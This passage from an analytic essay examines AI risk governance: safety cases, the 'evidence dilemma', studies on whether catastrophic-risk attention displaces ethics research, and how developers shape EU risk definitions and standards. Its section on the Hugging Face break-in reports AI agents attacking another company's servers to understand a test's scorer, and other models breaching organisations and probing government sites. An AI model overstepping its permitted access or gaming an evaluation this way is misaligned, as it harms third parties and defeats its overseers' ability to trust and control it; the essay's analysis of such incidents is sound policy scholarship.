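The most developed proposal for putting the burden on developers is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It comes from industries where failures can kill many people at once. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to have a safety case accepted by a regulator before they could operate. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

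*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The fourth kind is for much more powerful systems, where the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

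The biology trial can illustrate how such an argument works and how it can fail. The developer's main claim might be that releasing a chatbot will not materially increase the danger of a biological attack. It could support this by citing the trial as evidence that novices cannot use the chatbot to complete the laboratory work. A reviewer would reply that the trial used older models, that it could easily have missed a doubling, and that an attacker may not be a novice. The developer would then have to rely on controls, and show how often its screening software catches dangerous questions and how hard it is to trick. Setting out the argument in steps lets a critic challenge a particular step.

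A safety case also depends on assumptions about use. Lash and Wynne's introduction to *Risk Society* describes farm workers in Britain who reported that herbicides were making them ill. A government committee, made up mostly of toxicologists, found no risk provided that people made and used the chemicals under the correct conditions. The workers knew that instructions went missing, protective clothing was often inadequate and employers ignored the weather. The committee's conclusion may have been true, but few farms met its conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as one for "a given context", but a general-purpose chatbot can be used in almost any context.

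On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to keep records that agents cannot alter, and to measure how often models recognise that they are in a test and stop work above a set limit. The last proposal addresses the main weakness in the rule of three. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning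 but not the deployment of finished models.

IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that each could veto the run. Adding vetoes stops more flawed runs but also blocks more sound ones. Suppose that each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of rejecting a sound case. If they judge independently, they let through fewer than 1% of the flawed runs and block 27% of the sound ones, which makes the rule strongly precautionary. But the reviewers work for one company, read the same documents and want the same product to succeed, so they will tend to miss the same flaws. Since the Piper Alpha disaster, North Sea platform operators have had to convince someone outside the company that their safety case is sound.

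By 18 November OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable systems may become relative to people. According to A News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor what a model does.

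The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a week earlier without naming an initial limit, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports his admission that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has also asked for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The phrase fits Beck's argument, because a company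 that helps to write those definitions helps to decide which dangers anyone can prove.

### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 called it the "evidence dilemma". AI can change quickly, and a government that acts on early signs may impose useless or unnecessary measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may find that the danger has already arrived. This is the choice between F and M, but p may rise faster than anyone can measure it.

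Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the dilemma takes the supply of evidence for granted. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to release, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Casper and colleagues note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence while delaying regulation. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and list 15 measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

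Their history is selective, as are the critics' lists of false alarms. Tobacco and fossil fuels are memorable because the danger was real, and someone could reply with saccharin, where the alarm proved false. This objection weakens the analogy more than the recommendation. Registering a model is far less burdensome than banning it, so a false alarm does less harm, and a small probability of danger is enough to justify the rule. But a reporting duty does not prevent an attack by itself, so M is smaller too, and the duty is worth having only if someone will act on what it reveals.

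Some evidence will also be expensive no matter who has to provide it. Repeating the biology trial with enough people to detect a doubling would require about 860 novices to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, and the results would apply to models that companies had already replaced. No law requires a developer to pay for such a trial.

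## Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces other harms

Such a trial would also use money and researchers that could go to other work, such as audits of hiring software. In 2023 DAIR's researchers and the *Nature* editorial that Price answered made the broader complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

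Attention to catastrophic risk displaces other harms if it leaves them with less concern, research or money than they would otherwise have had. Suppose that grants for ethics research rise from $1 million to $2 million while grants for catastrophic risk rise from $1 million to $10 million. The ethics share falls from a half to a sixth, but displacement has occurred only if ethics researchers would otherwise have received more than $2 million.

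Attention to catastrophic risk could displace other harms in public concern, research, or policy and funding. Researchers can test for displacement in public concern with experiments, because they can control what people read. In research, they can count papers and track what authors publish over time. For policy and funding, they would need to compare budgets, grants and laws from before and after attention shifted. Findings in one area don't settle the others, since a legislator may drop a bill on discrimination while voters still worry about it.

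### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

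Three groups of participants each read five headlines with a few lines of text about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

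The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
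| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would produce negative values in the last three rows, and only one value there is negative. It narrowly missed significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, people also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

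This is good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not immediately make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants read a handful of headlines once, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Participants can also give both dangers a nine, whereas a committee with time for one bill has to choose. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

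The experiment also could not show what editors leave out, because the researchers chose the headlines. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language news articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks made up 50.6% of these effects and existential risks 7.24%, so extinction did not dominate the coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists put more weight on tangible social harms than academics did. But Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Their totals also cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether stories about bias became rarer when extinction made headlines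 in spring 2023.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public action, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. The team included people from advocacy organisations, which have a practical interest in finding persuasive messages. If the team is right, people who fear catastrophe have a reason to talk more about present harms.

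### What 69,290 conference papers show

The most detailed study of displacement in research is Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026). They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all humans. Black and Indigenous people became lesser humans by comparison, which served to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro think the definition of AI safety works in a similar way, by deciding whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They cite Max Tegmark, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that these issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct.

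The definition excludes harms that fall mainly on Black people and spare others, though it does not literally exclude Black people, since extinction would kill them too. Beck's question of "for whom" something is a risk applies here, and Wynter's argument gives a reason to expect a particular answer.

Silva and Oduro stated in advance that it would count against them if research on race grew alongside safety research at mainstream conferences, if safety researchers used evidence from people, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers did, or if papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

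They collected the main papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in ethics and society. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, keeping doubtful papers in the first two groups. A second, longer reading removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

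To check the sorting, they gave samples to a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper in the first reading, but on only 85% of decisions about whether ethics or safety was a main concern. One author then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 73% of them.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
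| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |

Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, but ethics research still grew faster than the conferences did. There were 1,213 ethics papers that year, and there would have been about 920 if ethics research had only kept pace with the conferences. Safety and ethics together gained 7.3 percentage points of all papers, and the share of all other topics fell by the same amount.

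Even so, there is some sign that safety research has crowded out ethics research. Ethics had a larger share of papers in some of the years between 2020 and 2025, and at the seven mainstream conferences its share fell to 4.2% by 2025, when safety reached 6.4%. Those conferences still accepted 836 ethics papers in 2025, more than twice as many as all ten conferences accepted in 2020. Ethics research may have grown more slowly than it would have without the boom in safety research, but these figures cannot show that it did.

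They also give reason to doubt that concern about catastrophic risk is the cause. Of the safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems or methods of controlling them. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, and commercial chatbots probably explain more of that rise than fear of extinction does. However, the study may undercount work on catastrophe because it leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of that work.

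### Race and the sorting rule

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race. Six of these mention it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms. The three ethics conferences published 55% of these 254 papers, compared with 2.5% of all the papers.

Silva and Oduro warn that this pattern is "partly true by construction". They classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. They chose this narrow definition because companies use it in their frameworks. So that their case doesn't depend on the classification, they rely on how often safety papers mention race, the words papers use for racial harm, and where the papers appear.

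The count of safety papers that mention race is weaker evidence than claimed, because the sorting had already moved most such papers to the ethics group. A similar problem affects the finding that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The coding instructions did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper about preventing a deadly epidemic might not be counted as mentioning it.

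The evidence on vocabulary and conferences is stronger because it does not depend on which group a paper was in. The clearest examples are studies of toxic-language filters, which are meant to make systems safer. Researchers found that these filters harm speakers of African American English, but described the problem as bias rather than a safety failure. A company that tests only whether its filter blocks abuse could miss that it also blocks some people's ordinary speech.

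None of this shows that safety research took attention away from race. Papers focused on race stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research throughout. Silva and Oduro have better evidence that safety researchers ignored race than that ethics researchers gave it less attention.

### Two groups of authors

If safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, one field could grow without noticing what the other had learned. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

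Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of these chains, which they take as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide. Some of their other results also make the divide look less sharp. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Slightly more than half of the authors on the map had papers that matched keywords from both fields.

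Two groups can both grow while remaining separate, so separation alone does not show displacement. If safety research draws people away from ethics, it probably does so when doctoral students choose their first topics. Roytburg and Miller had to leave out researchers with only one paper, so their analysis may miss this effect.

The size of each field also depends on how it is defined. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety, and found almost equal numbers of purely safety and purely ethics papers (2,874 and 2,959) over the whole period. Silva and Oduro matched part of that collection with their own and put only 27% of its safety papers in their safety group. The claim that safety overtook ethics is therefore true under the companies' definition, but a broader one might give a different date or put ethics ahead.

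### Laws, documents and grants

Displacement in policy and funding would do the most damage, but it has the least evidence. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents dated between January 2020 and January 2026, including enacted laws, bills and agency guidance. They used a language model's scores of how fully each document covered 24 risks. The documents covered security, technical robustness and governance failures more fully than most social, economic and environmental risks.

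People who believe displacement is happening can cite that result, but the documents also rarely mention interactions between AI agents, which worry researchers on catastrophic risk and played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The collection leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination, and the published totals do not show change over time. Hung and colleagues say that people may still be protected from harms the documents don't cover.

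Governments have sometimes addressed catastrophic risk and other harms at once. In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered safety tests for powerful models as well as discrimination, privacy and jobs. The British summit at Bletchley Park that week gave more attention to catastrophic risk, devoting three of its four sessions on risk to misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 and the law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other.

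The clearest loss is the British institute's work on bias, but the institute's new remit centred on security and crime, so fear of extinction explains the loss at most in part. Roytburg and Miller say the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 also largely neglected bias, and they blame the divide between the fields. That edition did discuss bias, and their criticism fits the 2026 edition better.

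Silva and Oduro found two company frameworks that address discrimination. Under Nvidia's, an ethics committee reviews unlawful discrimination "at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use. A policy on severe risks can evidently cover discrimination too, although most companies have chosen to leave it out.

The few grants that are easy to trace grew. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. These sums make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but two recipients of one donor's money are a tiny sample, and their grants might have grown faster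 without the attention to catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of grants by type of risk, or a similar breakdown of the safety institutes' budgets.

### Whether the two agendas help each other

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. It cites Hoes and Gilardi to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because they tested public opinion, not budgets. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

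The stronger argument for the rival view is that the two agendas often need the same rules. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside access to company records would help people investigate a biased hiring tool as well as an escaped agent. Researchers could share methods too. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability techniques from safety research could help auditors, and that ethics researchers' experience of involving affected people could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow.

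Even under shared rules, work on catastrophic risk and work on other harms compete for staff. A biologist who tests whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen cannot easily switch to insurance claims the next month, and an institute with a fixed budget must decide whom to hire. The two agendas probably help each other when legislators write transparency laws but compete when an institute sets its budget.

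To find out how much attention to catastrophic risk competes with attention to other harms, researchers would need to repeat the headline experiments over several months and ask participants to divide a fixed sum between dangers. They would also need to follow new researchers from before 2023 and see who changed subject, and why. The main question about funding is whether donors who now support work on catastrophic risk would otherwise have supported work on discrimination. If they would never have funded AI ethics, their grants took no money from it directly, though they may still have drawn away researchers. The British government could settle a small part of the question by publishing how many of its institute's staff worked on bias before February 2025, and what they did next.

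## Whether those who create the risk control its definition

Most of the evidence about AI risk belongs to the companies that create the risk. Beck thought this was typical of risk society, where he argued that the people who take a risk also define it and pass the harm on to others. The BSE affair fitted this account only in part, because a ministry, not the feed makers, defined the risk. AI allows a better test, since developers, officials and campaigners have fought over particular rules for several years and the drafts survive.

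Winning an argument about AI is different from writing the rule that decides later arguments. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found people promoting rival ways of seeing AI, for instance as a tool or as a kind of mind, and disagreeing over whether to slow its development. Public opinion on such questions can change with the next news story, but a rule stays in force. Once a law lists the dangers that developers must test for, they have to test for them even when nobody is worried. Anyone who fears a danger not on the list must first persuade a developer to look for it.

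Examples that support Beck's claim are easy to find, so it helps to decide in advance what would count against it. The claim would look wrong if legislators often imposed duties that the leading developers had jointly opposed, especially for risks missing from the developers' own frameworks. It would also look wrong if outsiders could get evidence without a company's consent and use it to show a cause of harm that the company denied. A rule that matches a company's view is weak evidence for the claim by itself, because the company may have judged the danger correctly.

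### The list of systemic risks, draft by draft

The best-documented case is the list of systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Commission-appointed experts published three drafts and a final text in eight months.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the list |
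| December 2024 | The same, with automated research now part of loss of human oversight | On the list, if large-scale and illegal |
| March 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; manipulation | On a separate list "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists criteria for selecting risks. Besides those that remain in the final Code, such as how quickly a harm could arise, they include whether international frameworks already recognise a risk, whether developers can assess it, and whether anyone has shown that parts of it can be measured. These last three are practical for a code that companies had to apply within months, but they favour dangers that somebody has already studied.

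The December 2024 draft still required developers to treat discrimination as a risk. It gave the example of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems", which describes the imaginary hiring tool well. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, write that this draft had already made discrimination optional, but according to the draft's text, the risk that developers only had to consider was privacy.

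When the drafters demoted these risks in March 2025, they said the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They had a respectable legal reason, since the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and quite simple software can discriminate.

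CDT replied that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models and treats risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research in which larger language models were better at processing African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the right kind of evidence for the drafters' own test, although one finding about dialect does not show that discrimination in general depends on advanced capabilities.

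CDT's objection to relying on other laws is stronger. Under the AI Act, a firm that builds a high-risk hiring tool must reduce the risks it can address through the tool's design or technical information, which may not include bias in the model it has bought. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The third draft would also have let developers withhold their measures for detecting bias from downstream firms, which would then have had to find the bias themselves.

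For each risk on the main list, a developer had to define levels of danger and say which level was unacceptable. It had to do this for an optional risk only if it selected that risk, and outside assessors needed to examine only the risks the developer had identified. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that developers could refuse to tell firms downstream about optional risks they had not selected. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also complained that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed.

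It is harder to show that companies caused the change. Torchio and Goodgeri report that industry strongly opposed strict rules on risk, that companies repeatedly threatened not to sign, and that American officials pressured the Commission. They also cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that companies had privileged access to meetings and workshops. Experts from two organisations that want stricter rules, one of them the Future of Life Institute, helped Torchio and Goodgeri with their brief. But the Commission itself said that the first draft drew on a workshop for model providers, in a notice that theinternetofthings.eu reposted as *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Participants in the working groups said the process became less transparent around the third draft.

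Companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), objected that the third draft kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency, which it thought would hurt smaller organisations. The chairs had described the second draft as a compromise between developers, civil society and others, but in their note on the changes to the list they did not say who had asked for what. The sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with a group of experts reading Article 3 literally.

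The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is slightly stricter than its third draft, which let signatories ignore risks they judged unrelated to advanced capabilities. Signatories now "will draw upon" non-discrimination, privacy and other examples when they list possible risks. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the end of the two-tier list, but a milder version survives, since developers can still justify excluding any risk except the four named ones. Discrimination can also count after it has happened, because signatories must report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations within 15 days of learning that their model was involved.

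Companies did not get everything they wanted. The final Code kept outside evaluations, though it exempted models similar to ones already judged safe. It also kept manipulation among the named risks. But the drafters removed a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, and the Commission promised signatories a lenient first year.

A definition in the final Code's glossary may matter more than any of this. Under it, a method of assessing risk is "best practice" if it is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission can still argue that an accepted method is unsuitable, and signatories may use better ones. But if all the leading developers use the same poor test for manipulation, that test is best practice by definition. This is stronger support for Beck's claim than the list itself, where the developers' influence is plausible but unproven.

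### The committee that writes the standards

For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, the AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. Regulators presume that a firm complies with the law if it follows an official standard. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21, to write these standards.

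In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The count is weak evidence of who persuaded whom, and some consultants may work for public clients. National standards bodies, not individual members, cast the final votes. Still, drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, and a company can spare an engineer for that more easily than a charity can.

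Such committees usually build on international standards, which define risk differently from the AI Act. Griffin (2024), in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk*, notes that the International Organization for Standardization defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it in terms of harm. A firm using the international definition could list a lawsuit over biased hiring as a risk and consider the rejected applicants only as people who might sue.

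The Commission's own research centre noticed the difference in 2024 and warned that European standards would have to deal with risks to people. CDT points out that the Commission may also write its own rules if it thinks a standard neglects fundamental rights. The committee members therefore decide first what compliance means, but the Commission can override them if it has the staff to do so.

The committee has also affected when the law applies. It missed its original 2025 deadline, and the lack of finished standards was a main reason for postponing the rules on recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay gave firms that sell hiring tools 16 more months before the rules apply, but it is not evidence of deliberate stalling, because writing standards by consensus is slow in any field.

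### Who pays for the research

A standard can only require tests that exist, and companies employ more and more of the people who invent them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this shift in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in *Science* in 2023.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates going to industry in North America | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
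| Papers at leading conferences with an author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that industry built | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

They also compared budgets. American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The industry figure covers much more than research, so the gap in research spending is smaller, but still large.

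Companies can influence research without changing any results, because they choose which questions their staff work on and which models outsiders may study. Company involvement in research is common, as earlier examples in the dispute show. Google employed most of the people who wrote the leading taxonomy of AI harms, and the AI companies' industry body helped to fund the biology trial. Griffin discloses that Google and TikTok paid for her to attend an event that informed her essay. The payment evidently did not determine her conclusions, since the essay criticises the power that European law gives to large platforms.

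A company can tolerate a great deal of criticism from its own staff and still decide which criticism appears under its name, as Timnit Gebru's career shows. She was working at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published their audit of three face-analysis products, including Microsoft's. Two years later, at Google, managers told her to withdraw the paper on ever larger language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned.

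White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, see a similar problem for social scientists who advise on AI. If they put up with industry's interference, companies may use their work for narrow technical ends, but if they resist, they may lose their place in the discussion. One example is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's expert group on AI and complained in 2019 that industry had sidelined and diluted academics' objections. He had helped to prepare a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the published guidelines called them "critical concerns". Industry may have got the wording it wanted in the guidelines, but five years later elected legislators banned one of those uses, the social scoring of citizens, in the AI Act.

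### Who knew what after the break-in at Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 showed that the developer of an AI system can hold the evidence linking it to harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

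The developer was a week behind events in its own laboratory, which supports White and Lidskog's main argument that ignorance is a regular part of decisions about AI and that developers share it. Engineers assemble large systems from code that others wrote, and a trained network provides no explanation of what it has learned. In one of White and Lidskog's examples, a student trained a program to pick out photographs of animals, but it learned to recognise the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. More research will reduce this ignorance but cannot end it, because nobody can test every situation before release or anticipate every surprise. White and Lidskog conclude that the places where people use AI need measures to limit the damage when it fails.

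Their argument corrects a careless reading of Beck, which assumes that the people who define a risk understand it and hide it. OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents were doing, but it controlled the means of finding out, including the records of what the agents wrote to one another.

On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly to understand the test's scorer rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning, and METR could explain the motive only because OpenAI let it see them. METR's account was unflattering to OpenAI, which shows that access a company grants voluntarily can produce uncomfortable findings, but this approach would not help with a company that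 refused. The embedded evaluators who arrived that autumn also depend on an invitation.

The developer usually chooses when to disclose an incident unless a victim speaks first. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, which dated back to April according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). An organisation with good security logs can sometimes force the timing of disclosure, as Hugging Face did.

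### Accomplished facts

A company can also settle a question by releasing a product, without arguing about it. *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy* (Curran, 2017) uses Beck's theory to argue that digital firms have the power to create "social faits accomplis outside of democratic control". Its three examples are changes in how people spend time together and alone, the threat that AI will increase unemployment and inequality, and the environmental damage from devices that are always on and constantly upgraded.

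In a case from after Beck wrote, OpenAI's decision about when to release ChatGPT changed the categories of European law. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by what people used them for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and it had no single purpose to sort it by. Within a few months millions of people were using it, so keeping it off the market until the law was ready was politically unrealistic. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, and with them the notion of systemic risk.

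But legislators reached a political agreement in December 2023, a little over a year after the release, and the new rules bound OpenAI. That is fast for a law of this size, and it shows that the accomplished fact was still subject to democratic control. Curran's argument holds up better on employment. The Code's four named risks, the catastrophic-risk acts of California, New York and Illinois, and the leading developers' thresholds all omit job losses, although most Americans told Pew they were highly concerned about them. By the time a legislature decides whether unemployment counts as a risk of AI, employers may have reorganised the work.

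### Rules that companies did not want

Companies have lost some important fights. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the digital industry's spending on lobbying the EU at €151 million a year in 2025, and the AI Act still became law. Meta refused to sign the Code but must obey the Act. In the United States, investors and the president of OpenAI backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the bill the following month.

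Two California bills, both sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, make a useful comparison. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks like those the leading ones already had, and it lets them choose the risk thresholds. Trade groups opposed that bill too, but Anthropic endorsed it.

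Developers have a lot of influence over what counts as an adequate test and how much risk is acceptable, because officials seldom have enough staff or evidence to settle these questions without them. But developers do not decide whether there will be rules, and they cannot keep every unwelcome risk off a public list. This claim is narrower than Beck's and easier to defend.

Binding demands for information, which don't need a company's consent, could change that. Griffin reports that in less than a year the Commission opened five formal investigations under the Digital Services Act and sent more than 20 preliminary requests for information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. It has had comparable powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered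 seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

Griffin doubts that such powers give the public much control over the definition of risk. Under the DSA, platforms first assess their own risks, private audit firms check the assessments, and the Commission makes the final judgement. The law encourages platforms to consult the groups most affected by a risk, but they can do so only after somebody has decided what the risk is. She also warns that the Commission is a political body with its own agenda. When it overrules a company, the power to define the risk passes from one powerful institution to another, and the people exposed to the risk may gain nothing. Her warning is fair, but the Commission, unlike a company's safety team, must defend its decisions in court.

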